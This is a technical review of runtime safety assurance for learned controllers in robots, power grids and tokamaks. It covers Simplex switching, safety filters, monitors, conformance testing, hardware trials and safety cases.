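Simplex pairs a high-performance controller, which may be learned, with a trusted backup controller. In every control cycle, a decision module chooses between them, letting the learned controller act only if the backup could still recover the system afterwards.

The backup controller must take over before the machine reaches a state from which it cannot recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can save. Engineers therefore need a proved recoverable set, the states from which the backup keeps the machine within its limits from then on. Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and reachability analysis can all supply one. The switch may act too late if the computed set is larger than the true one, and the backup takes over unnecessarily if the set is much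 smaller.

The switch also has to allow for reaction time. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 metre to stop. If the backup takes effect up to 0.1 seconds after the check, the learned controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. The robot would cover 0.21 metres and reach 2.2 m/s, then need another 1.21 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act while the robot is at least 1.42 metres from the wall.

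The 0.1 seconds must be a maximum that includes sensing, computing and communication, because an average would leave the slower cycles unprotected. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that shrinks the recoverable set by the fastest possible change in the state multiplied by the length of a cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the backup run in every cycle.

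### A microgrid and a delivery robot

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, supervised a neural network that controls the voltage of a solar inverter. Their backup was droop control, a conventional rule that adjusts an inverter's voltage and frequency in proportion to the power it supplies. They proved the backup safe with a barrier function h, which is positive in recoverable states. In each cycle, the decision module predicts the next value of h under the network's command u and switches to droop control if

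predicted h − λ(u) ≤ 0

where λ(u) is the largest possible error in the prediction. It also switches if the state could leave the range in which λ is valid before the next check.

In tests on a detailed real-time simulator, the voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The researchers checked whether the switch acts too early by replacing the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the switch handed over to droop control 2.8 cycles, or about 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. In ordinary runs with only the solar inverter, the network reached the target voltage in 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for droop control, and the switch never acted.

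In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a real wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The learned controller imitates a human driver, and the backups are two versions of a conventional path-following program. The researchers computed each backup's recoverable set in advance, separately for different curves in the path, which took about 100 minutes per backup. At run time, the robot estimates how sharply the path bends and looks up the matching set. Deciding which controller to use took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds across 81,749 measurements, out of a 50-millisecond cycle. These measurements do not prove that a decision can never take longer.

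They then injected faults that reversed the steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. Checking the predicted state one cycle ahead was enough in these simulations, but the real robot needed a much longer prediction.

| Cycles predicted ahead | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 2.31 m |
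| 10 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.68 m |

The equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Predicting further ahead compensates for these, but the researchers chose the number of cycles by trial, so the proof does not show that 15 cycles are always enough. With the learned controller driving and a prediction of 12 cycles, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres in three runs, and a backup took over about once per run.

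Some useful backup controllers are too complex to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks at run time. The supervisor accepts a new command only if it comes with a sequence of backup commands that passes a safety check. Otherwise, the machine follows the last sequence that passed. In a case study, this method prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s even though their neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

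### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the whole command, even if only a small part of it is dangerous. A safety filter instead finds the safe command closest to the one the learned controller requested:

minimise ‖u − u_requested‖² over all available commands u
subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

The second line is the barrier condition, which limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of its safe set.

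Suppose a robot is 0.3 metres from a person and moving towards them at speed u. If h is the distance d and α is 2 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 2d, because d falls at rate u. The speed limit is therefore 0.6 m/s. If the learned controller requests 1.0 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.6, the nearest permitted speed. A request for 0.4 m/s passes unchanged. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at the limit covers 0.06 metres before the next check, and the limit falls to 0.48 m/s. The distance shrinks by a fifth in each cycle and never reaches zero. If the cycle lasted half a second, the robot would reach the person by the next check.

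The same calculation can keep a battery from overcharging. If a 10 kWh battery holds 9.8 kWh and the controller acts every five minutes, the battery can charge at no more than 0.2 kWh ÷ (1/12 hour) = 2.4 kW until the next decision, ignoring losses. The filter would cut a 5 kW request to 2.4 kW.

In a building, a simple switch from the learned controller to the ordinary thermostat may be enough. If a room must stay below 26 °C and can warm by at most 0.1 °C per minute, a learned controller that acts every five minutes should hand over at 25.5 °C, or earlier if the cooling takes time to work.

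### Barrier, predictive and discrete filters

Filters differ in how they represent the safe set and how much they compute while the machine runs. The first four rows of the table follow the comparison in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026).

| Filter | Prepared in advance | Work in each cycle | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The largest safe set, on a grid of states | Look up the current state | The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
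| Barrier | A barrier function | Optimize one command | A good function is hard to find for nonlinear machines |
| Predictive | A small safe end region, such as standing still | Optimize a sequence of commands that ends there | Long computations for nonlinear machines |
| Model predictive shielding | A backup controller and a safe end region | Simulate the backup | It can use only recoveries the backup can perform |
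| Discrete shield | The risk of each action in each state | Remove actions that are too risky | It needs a model with a manageable number of states |

A predictive filter can allow a higher speed than a cautious barrier. If the robot near the person can brake at 2 m/s² and the cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, a predictive filter would permit 0.91 m/s instead of 0.6. The robot would cover 0.09 metres before the next check and need another 0.21 to stop. This would leave no gap between the robot and the person, so engineers would require some clearance.

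Discrete shields suit controllers that choose from a list of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds the shield automatically from a temporal-logic specification and at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the probability that each action eventually leads to harm and removes actions whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001, though even risks this small add up over many actions.

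### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A filter that receives a wrong distance will enforce the wrong speed limit. Monitors look for signs that a network is working outside the conditions of its training. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes one that works as follows:

1. Train a second network to compress images and reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error serves as a strangeness score.
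2. Compare the score with those of familiar images kept out of training, as in conformal prediction. The p-value is the share of familiar images that score at least as high.
3. Combine the p-values p₁, …, p_N of several reconstructions or of recent images into

M = ∫₀¹ Π εpₖ^(ε−1) dε

4. Raise an alarm if M stays high.

Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, while ten of 0.05 give about 2,100. A single p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence, but ten in a row are very unlikely by chance. For familiar images with independent p-values, M exceeds 1,000 in at most one test in 1,000. With a camera that takes 20 images per second, that could still mean a false alarm every 50 seconds, which may be too often. Consecutive images also resemble each other, so their p-values are not independent.

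Koutsoukos tested a related monitor, trained on images of aircraft and ground vehicles, on airport images in which people were the unfamiliar class. The area under its ROC curve was about 0.85, meaning that an image of a person scored as more unfamiliar than an image from a known class in about 85% of random pairs. With an area that low, no threshold can catch nearly all the people while rarely raising false alarms.

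Other monitors predict that a robot is about to fail its task, but a correct alarm is useless if no response can still prevent the failure. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether responses could still help by restoring a simulator to saved moments and trying different ones, 128,340 times in total. Of 66 failed runs of the vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT, only 34 contained a moment when continuing or using a scripted recovery move had an estimated success rate of at least 50%.

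False alarms also waste time. Suppose a robot fails 10% of its attempts, stopping a failure early saves a quarter of the time a reset takes, and each false alarm wastes as much time as 1.2 resets. Over 100 attempts, a perfect detector saves the time of 2.5 resets, and about two false alarms would cancel that saving. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do worse than never intervening if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. None of the real monitors they tested did better than never intervening. However, they counted only time and resets, so many more false alarms could be acceptable from a monitor that prevents injuries.

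### Checking a command just before it takes effect

A command can also become wrong after the controller has chosen it. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that decides to restart a conveyor. The decision takes about a second, and the command may then wait for approval. If an operator pauses the line during that time to clear a jam, the command still looks valid when it arrives.

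In one system, each command carries its assumptions, such as "the line is running", and an expiry time. A program checks both again just before releasing the command. The location of the last check matters most. When the check used a slightly delayed copy of the line's state, 567 of 1,100 commands acted on a paused line. The researchers had timed the pauses to fall around the check, so this is not a normal failure rate. When the line's own controller made the last check in the same cycle as it carried out the command, none of the 1,100 commands acted on a paused line.

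That check can still miss a pause that has already ended. When the line was paused and quickly restarted, the controller detected that it was running again and carried out 285 of 1,000 outdated commands. To prevent this, the controller can increase a version number whenever the line's state changes and reject any command that carries an old number. This method stopped all 1,000 outdated commands.

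The version number must cover only what the command depends on. D'Agati and colleagues replayed a month of factory records with a simulated 30-minute delay between decision and release, and counted both kinds of error.

| Check before release | Missed: outdated commands released | False alarms: valid commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 of 35 | 0 of 1,963 |
| Has anything in the plant changed? | 0 of 35 | 41 of 1,963 |
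| Has anything the command depends on changed? | 0 of 35 | 0 of 1,963 |

The test included only 35 outdated commands, so the missed-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.9%. Stop commands skip the check because an outdated reason should never delay a stop. The researchers used software controllers and do not claim that the system ensures physical safety. The system cannot detect an unstated assumption unless the operator has made it mandatory.

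### Wrong estimates, frozen robots and conflicting limits

The most basic objection to safety filters is that they depend on an accurate state estimate. *Physical AI* therefore calls for fresh estimates with justified error bounds. If the robot's distance sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the filter should treat a reading of 0.3 metres as 0.2 and limit the robot's speed to 0.4 m/s. This margin works for errors of known size but not for a person the camera misses. New information can also shrink the safe set abruptly, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes. A robot can prepare for someone stepping out from behind a corner by treating the space it cannot see as occupied, but it will then move more slowly.

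A filter can also leave a robot stuck. If the goal lies directly behind a round obstacle, the learned controller keeps commanding motion toward the obstacle, and the filter keeps removing that part of the command until nothing is left. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) tuned the controller and the filter together, which removed such stopping points in simulated obstacle-avoidance tasks while keeping the safety guarantee. Their method covers linear systems with linear controllers. For vision-language-action robots, *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) trains on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so that the robot can continue after a filter pushes it off course.

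Near the edge of the safe set, a filter may switch on and off rapidly, which wears out motors. Simplex systems reduce this by returning control to the network only once the state is well inside the recoverable set. Blending the commands of the network and the backup controller would be smoother, but if one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command can drive the robot straight into it.

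Several limits together may leave no safe command. If a person 0.3 metres in front of the robot walks towards it at 1 m/s, the filter requires u ≤ 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the robot must back away at 0.4 m/s or more. If there is also a wall 0.1 metres behind the robot, the same rule limits its reverse speed to 0.2 m/s, and no command meets both limits. *FAITH* (2026) points out that an ordinary filter does not define the least harmful command in such a case.

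Engineers can rank the limits in advance by letting the filter exceed them and setting a penalty for each. A much larger penalty for the person than for the wall would make the robot back away at 0.4 m/s. Planning ahead can also keep the machine out of situations where it cannot meet every limit. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) reports simulations of a ground robot in which one barrier method broke a safety limit eight times because its optimization problem had no solution, while three methods that looked further ahead never did. A predictive filter always keeps a plan that leads to its safe end region, but this guarantee again depends on the model.

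### Machines that cannot simply switch off

Many robots can stop as a backup, but a balancing robot falls over without power. It needs a simple balance controller as its backup, and the recoverable set depends on how far the robot leans. If the wheels can accelerate at 3 m/s², they can catch a robot that is momentarily still at a lean of up to about 17°, where g tan θ equals 3 m/s². If the robot is already falling, the switch to the backup must happen at a smaller lean. Hobbs and colleagues describe similar backups for other machines that cannot stop, such as flying a fixed-wing aircraft in a safe circle or putting a spacecraft into a safe orbit.

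Protective relays already act as independent supervisors in power grids. A relay measures current or voltage at its own location and opens a circuit breaker when the reading passes a fixed setting, regardless of what the controllers command. Disconnecting equipment this way protects it but can strain the rest of the grid. Droop control is a better fallback for an inverter because it keeps the inverter connected and needs only local measurements.

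On a power grid, a shield that falls back on doing nothing may not be safe. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) simulated a shield that blocks any switching action predicted to load a line above 98% of its limit and leaves the grid as it is instead. After a line failure on a 14-bus grid, the learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 50 of 200 steps without the shield and 158 with it. But the average peak line load with the shield was still 114% of the limit, probably because inaction does not relieve a line that is already overloaded. On a 118-bus grid, the controller completed all 200 steps even without the shield, so that test shows no benefit.

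A fallback that works for one inverter may also behave differently when thousands switch to it at once. Damare and colleagues tested microgrids with up to three power sources, where only the solar inverter had a learned controller. For a larger grid, engineers would have to analyse both the switch and the grid's behaviour with every inverter under droop control.

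## Testing whether the guarantee holds on the real machine

A safety proof for a controller or its supervisor applies to a model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. The wheeled robot with two backup controllers, for example, stayed within its 1-metre limit in simulation but strayed more than 11 metres on a real floor. Engineers therefore have to measure how much the machine's behaviour differs from the model's and check whether the proof still holds despite the difference.

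### What a proof assumes

| Assumption about | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The wheels never slip | The floor is wet |
| Sensor noise | Distance readings are within 0.1 m | A shiny wall deflects the beam |
| Delay | Commands take effect within 0.1 s | The computer is busy with another task |
| Disturbances | Gusts stay below 8 m/s | A storm arrives |
| Starting states | The quadrotor starts almost at rest | Someone launches it from a moving boat |
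| Other actors | The car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | It hits a truck and stops dead |

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the role of such assumptions as an implication:

(the guarantee holds for the model) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the guarantee holds for the machine)

One review covered 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance. The researchers marked each passage that stated a guarantee or an assumption behind one, labelled the passages by topic, and grouped the labels into categories. This gave 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Of the labels on assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model, 19.0% external factors such as the environment and faults, 18.7% physical factors such as starting states and actuator limits, and only 8.5% sensing and perception. Assumptions specific to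 neural networks were also rare.

Li and colleagues found that many papers rely on accurate sensing without stating it, so the low count for sensing doesn't show that sensing rarely matters. One paper does state its assumption, that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, and an engineer can check this against a log. Li and colleagues left out research on security, scheduling and human interaction, so their counts are weak evidence about those topics.

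### Adding the model's error to the proof

To validate a model, engineers usually fit it to some recordings, use it to predict others, bound the remaining error, and then repeat the proof with that error included as a disturbance.

Suppose a delivery robot follows a line, and x is its sideways distance from the line in metres. The engineers fit the model x⁺ = 0.8x, which means that the controller removes a fifth of the deviation in every step. On new recordings, the predictions are wrong by up to 0.08 metres per step, so the model becomes

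x⁺ = 0.8x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.08

The robot must stay within 0.5 metres of the line. From the edge of that range, the next deviation is at most 0.8(0.5) + 0.08 = 0.48 metres, so a robot that starts within the range never leaves it. The proof holds for errors up to 0.1 metres. If wet floors raise the error to 0.12 metres, the next deviation could be 0.52 metres and the proof fails.

The robot may stay in its lane even if the proof fails. If it started on the line, it would leave the lane only after nine errors of 0.12 metres in a row, all in the same direction. Random errors rarely do this, but a bent axle could cause such a run. The engineers could exclude wet floors from the operating domain or improve the controller. If the controller removed 30% of the deviation per step, a robot 0.5 metres from the line would be at most 0.47 metres from it after the next step, even on a wet floor.

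### Conformance testing

Future errors can exceed the largest error in a set of recordings. Conformance testing addresses this by checking recorded behaviour against everything the model allows. The most common version, reachset conformance, requires the model's reachable set at every time step to contain every output the machine can produce. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, describe this condition as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from model to machine. However, *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that engineers can check the condition only for the samples they have and cannot prove it in general.

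To build a conformant model, engineers first choose where unknown errors enter the equations. A linear program then finds the error bounds that give the smallest reachable sets enclosing every recorded run. Tang and Althoff did this for two robot arms that strike a rigid surface five times at each of seven speeds. Their model switches between free motion and contact, so they allowed for errors at the switch as well as during the motion.

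With n recorded runs and p fitted bounds, the model encloses a new run with an average probability of at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

provided that the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, fitted seven bounds to 200 short recordings of a KUKA industrial robot. The formula guarantees 96.5% on average, and the model covered about 98% of new recordings. Each recording had only five samples, 0.1 seconds apart, and the old and new ones came from the same 34 motions. The result therefore says little about a motion unlike those.

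*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) describes a similar test on a tenth-scale car. Bounds fitted to three runs, with targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, covered 96.4%, 98.2% and 98.2% of a separate run. The last figure is just below its target, possibly by chance.

Reachset conformance checks each time step separately, which is enough for a requirement such as "the angle never exceeds 2°" but not for every requirement. Suppose a model allows a pendulum's angle to be +1° or −1° at each of two steps but never lets it change sign between them. A real pendulum that goes from +1° to −1° passes the step-by-step check, even though the model cannot reproduce its motion. A proof from the model that the angle never changes sign would therefore be wrong for this pendulum. Trace conformance avoids this error by requiring the model to reproduce whole runs. In simulated pendulum tests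 by Lützow and colleagues, models fitted for reachset conformance enclosed 99% of new runs step by step but could not reproduce any of them as a whole.

A guarantee based on few recordings is weak even when every test succeeds. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) fitted one model to six tests of a car brake in dry, wet and corroded conditions. The model also enclosed two tests that they had held back. But with six bounds and six runs, the formula guarantees only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. The researchers acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests, with varied braking commands.

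### From simulation to everyday use

Engineers usually replace the simulated parts of a system with real ones in stages, so that each stage can reveal errors the previous one could not.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing | Faulty logic, poor tuning, dangerous combinations of conditions |
| Controller hardware with a simulated plant | The controller's computer and its connections | Missed deadlines, lost messages, rounding, wrong signs or units |
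| Power hardware in the loop | Also the inverter or motor drive | Current limits, overheating, electrical noise, unexpected shutdowns |
| Restricted trial | The whole machine, in limited conditions | Sensor faults, missing physics, mistakes by operators |
| Wider use | Many machines in everyday conditions | Rare events, wear, machines that disturb each other |

In the second stage, a real-time simulator calculates the plant's response and sends the controller the signals its sensors would produce. Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that a simulation engine often fixes the order of events implicitly, while real hardware adds delays, limited update rates and imprecise actuators. A delay of one update was enough to destabilize the two-inverter feeder, so a voltage controller could pass in simulation and oscillate when run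 on its own computer.

In power hardware-in-the-loop testing, an amplifier turns the simulated grid's voltage into a real one and applies it to a real inverter. The simulator measures the inverter's current and uses it to calculate the next voltage. This lets engineers test the inverter's response to a short circuit without causing one on the public grid. The amplifier adds a delay that can make a stable system oscillate or hide fast effects, so engineers have to check the test rig too.

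Software that advises people needs to be tested with people using it. AZoM reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services will test AI tools for grid operators on different scenarios in the laboratory's operations centre. RAND recommends that regulators create "sandboxes" where companies can test AI applications before using them on the grid.

When a later stage reveals a failure, engineers should try to reproduce it in simulation. If they can't, the model is missing something, and any proof based on it is in doubt.

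### A verified racing car in a real corridor

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, followed proofs about learned controllers with trials on a physical car. The car is a tenth of normal size and drives at up to about 2.4 m/s through corridors with right-angled turns. Its only sensor is a lidar scanner. In the main tests, a neural network read 21 of the scanner's 1,081 rays ten times a second and chose a steering angle of up to 15° to either side.

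The proof used a standard model of the car's motion and a geometric model of the lidar. The lidar model calculates each reading from the car's position and the surrounding walls, and assumes that every ray returns from the first wall it hits, up to a range of 5 metres. The requirement was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the corridor stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, which is long enough to take one turn.

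The researchers used Verisig, a reachability tool, and divided the strip into slices 0.2 or 0.5 centimetres wide. Each slice took an average of 1 to 2.4 hours. They verified seven of 12 controllers. The networks took only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went on the car and especially the lidar, because a ray may hit different walls depending on the car's exact position. With 41 rays, two of 100 slices never finished, and with 61 rays the verification failed.

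They then drove the real car through a corridor of the same dimensions. Each controller made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, an easier standard than staying 0.3 metres away. The table groups the results in two ways. DDPG and TD3 are the reinforcement-learning algorithms used to train the networks.

| Controllers | Safe runs, reflectors covered | Safe runs, reflectors exposed |
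|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

The lidar violated one of the proofs' assumptions, so the crashes do not show an error in the proofs. When a ray hits a reflective surface, such as metal, it can bounce away from the scanner, which then shows open space where there is a wall. Covering the reflective surfaces removed most of these false readings, but not all.

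When the reflectors were covered, verified controllers drove safely in 91% of runs and unverified ones in 90%. These results do not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlated strongly with safe driving in that setting. With the reflectors exposed, the training algorithm affected safety far more than verification did. The two verified DDPG controllers completed 2 of 20 runs safely, and one of them crashed every time, while the four unverified ones completed 20 of 40.

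The effort each proof took was a better warning. Both verified DDPG controllers needed the narrower slices, while all five verified TD3 controllers passed with the wider ones. This suggests that small changes in the DDPG controllers' inputs had large effects.

The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn. Of four controllers they tried, the one that had crashed in every exposed run was safe in 24% of simulations, and the two TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. But the researchers could not train a controller that stayed safe when the rays were missing. A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), models such faults as noise chosen by an adversary. A proof on that model would cover real reflections if they fit its description of the noise.

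### Learned control of a fusion plasma

Fusion engineers have had more success transferring learned controllers from simulation to hardware, though without a safety proof. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Its controller has to adjust the coil voltages thousands of times a second, because the plasma can otherwise drift into the wall within milliseconds.

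Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks in a simulator and ran them on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne without further tuning. To guard against errors in the simulator, they modelled the delays, noise and voltage offsets of the real equipment, and varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile during training. They also knew the simulator was poor in some regions, so they ended any training run that entered one and penalized the network, which learned to stay where the simulator was reliable.

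In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network, which sent commands to 19 coils 10,000 times a second. In a basic test lasting about a second, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in its shape, well within the target limits of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Other networks produced more difficult shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. These results measure accuracy in individual demonstrations, not how often a controller would lose the plasma.

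In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used the approach on a larger tokamak in San Diego. The network took over only near the end of a plasma shot, to avoid disturbing other experiments, and the standard fast controller for vertical position could stay on as a backup.

The trial exposed a gap in the first training method. In one shot with more heating than in training, the network kept the plasma centred but produced 15% less total coil current than the reference, and the plasma's edge moved much closer to the wall. The team changed how the simulator treated temperature and pressure, and varying the heating then had no visible effect on the next controllers. They kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target, although the X-point, a feature near the plasma's edge, was still typically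 off by 4 centimetres vertically, compared with 0.4 horizontally. Subbotin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to differences between the simulated and actual current near the plasma's edge.

Learned control has since spread to other tokamaks. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes a demonstration on MAST Upgrade in Britain, and *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work for EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U in China. Routine use is further away. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping on TCV with a different neural method but still lists routine operation as future work.

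For a power plant, Subbotin and colleagues suggest defining a narrow range of normal operation and triggering the machine's protection systems whenever the plasma leaves that range. The network would then have to work only in conditions where engineers had tested it.

### Changes after approval

A model that matched the machine during testing may stop matching it later. In the line-following example, the tests gave an error bound of 0.08 metres, and the proof holds for errors up to 0.1. If worn tyres raise the error to 0.09, the proof still holds with the new bound, but at 0.11 it fails. A robot that logs its prediction errors can therefore warn its operators before it leaves its lane.

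Retraining changes the closed loop even when the plant stays the same. If a new controller removes only a tenth of the deviation per step, the robot could move from 0.5 metres to 0.9(0.5) + 0.08 = 0.53 metres, and the proof fails. The new controller may also steer the plant into states that the recordings do not cover, where there is little evidence for the old error bound.

In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues doubled the gain of the pressure controller. In the next test, pressure rose faster than the old model allowed and left its predicted range between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. They updated the error bounds by requiring the new set W′ to enclose the new data and to satisfy

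W′ ⊇ λW

where W is the old set and λ expresses how far the old data still apply. With λ = 1, the bounds can only grow, which suits an unchanged machine. With λ = 0, engineers start again from the new data. The researchers chose 0.99 because they had only one new test. The bound on one pressure error grew from 1.30 to 1.71, and the bound on the torque error from 0.27 to 0.73. The new model encloses that test by construction, so it needs further tests to show that it predicts well. If engineers have no new data at all, they can widen the bounds by judgement, but this gives no statistical guarantee.

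Engineers have less to redo if they model each part of a machine separately. Lützow and colleagues proved that conformant models of the parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, including when the parts form feedback loops. If a machine has five parts with three versions each, engineers can fit 15 small models instead of testing 243 complete machines. The combined model usually has wider error bounds than one fitted to the whole machine.

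When an operator opens a switch on a power grid, the plant can change within seconds, and a stable voltage controller may become unstable. Engineers can check each planned configuration in advance and fall back on a conventional controller in any other, but even five switches allow 32 configurations. The DIII-D team faced a similar problem because technicians can rewire the tokamak's coils between shots, and each of the team's learned controllers works with only one wiring pattern.

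### When many operators use AI

A controller's surroundings also change when other operators adopt learned software. RAND's grid simulations, in which performance fell as AI spread, are an early attempt to study this. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, modelled power producers that choose how much to generate and load aggregators that choose how much to consume. At each step, one operator may change its choice. It selects action a with a probability proportional to

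e^(T u(a))

where u(a) is its payoff and T sets how strongly it prefers better options. With T = 1 and two options whose payoffs differ by 3, it picks the worse one about 5% of the time.

Operators with AI could choose any level of generation or consumption, while those without it could move only to levels near their current one. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting, with one to 12 AI users of each type. They tracked a welfare score that falls when supply and demand do not match.

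With one AI user of each type, the score rose slowly towards its best value. With three, it rose faster and stayed there. With six or more, it rose faster still, but a growing number of runs then fell towards a much worse equilibrium. Occasional bad choices caused these falls. An operator with a full range of options can create a large imbalance in one move, which the next operator may be unable to correct. Operators with few options steadied the system because they make smaller mistakes.

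Restricting AI users to nearby options prevented the collapse, but the score settled about 60 times as far below zero as in the stable runs with few AI users. It was still well above the worse equilibrium. Giving AI users faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger preference for the best option did not cause a similar decline.

These simulations are weak evidence about real grids. The "AI" in them is only a wider choice of actions, and none of the operators learn. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published model they built on, and they call their work exploratory. The simulated grid also has no central authority that can make several operators correct an imbalance together, and they suggest such coordination might allow recovery.

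RAND recommends either having humans oversee AI in critical infrastructure or limiting AI to non-critical roles. It also wants regulators to require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system. Without these reports, engineers testing a new controller would have to guess how many of the operators around it use learned software.

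## Standards, law and the safety case

A developer with test results, proofs and a runtime supervisor still needs permission to operate. Depending on the machine, this is a manufacturer's own declaration, an outside assessor's certificate or a regulator's licence. In each case, someone has to judge whether the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of British nuclear sites must have one, and Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

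Engineers start a safety case with a claim, such as "this robot will not drive into anyone", and break it into smaller claims until test results, proofs or certificates can support each one directly. They explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one, and they list the assumptions, which are conditions that the argument needs but the evidence does not establish. They often draw all this as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols.

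For example, a learned planner might choose the route and speed of a warehouse robot that carries boxes. A certified speed limiter, a conventional unit with its own laser scanner, sits between the planner and the motors. It caps the speed at 1.5 m/s and brakes when it detects anything in the robot's path within 4 metres. The safety case's main claim is that the robot will not drive into a person in this warehouse unless the limiter's hardware fails, which is rare.

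| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches a person | Brake tests with a full load | People walk at up to 1.6 m/s and come into view at least 4 m ahead |
| The limiter rarely fails dangerously | Certified failure rates for the scanner, logic and brakes that add up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or PL d | Staff replace worn parts on schedule |
| The scanner detects everyone in the robot's path | Tests with dark clothing and crouching people | Nobody leans into the path above the scanner's beam |
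| The planner cannot change or disable the limiter | Wiring diagrams and a review of the data links | Nobody adds equipment without a new review |

The first claim holds if the limiter reacts within 0.2 seconds and the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s². The robot then travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking. This takes 1.2 seconds, during which a person walking towards it covers 1.92 metres. The total is 2.97 metres, less than the 4 metres available. If worn brakes managed only 1 m/s², the total would be 4.15 metres and the claim would be false, so the safety case also needs a schedule of brake inspections.

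None of this evidence concerns the planner's failure rate, so the developer can retrain the planner every week without revising the argument, provided the update cannot change the limiter. But the limiter covers only one hazard. The planner could still turn the robot so sharply that boxes fall on someone, or park it in front of a fire exit. Each of these hazards needs its own claim, and if no other safeguard covers one of them, the developer needs evidence about the planner.

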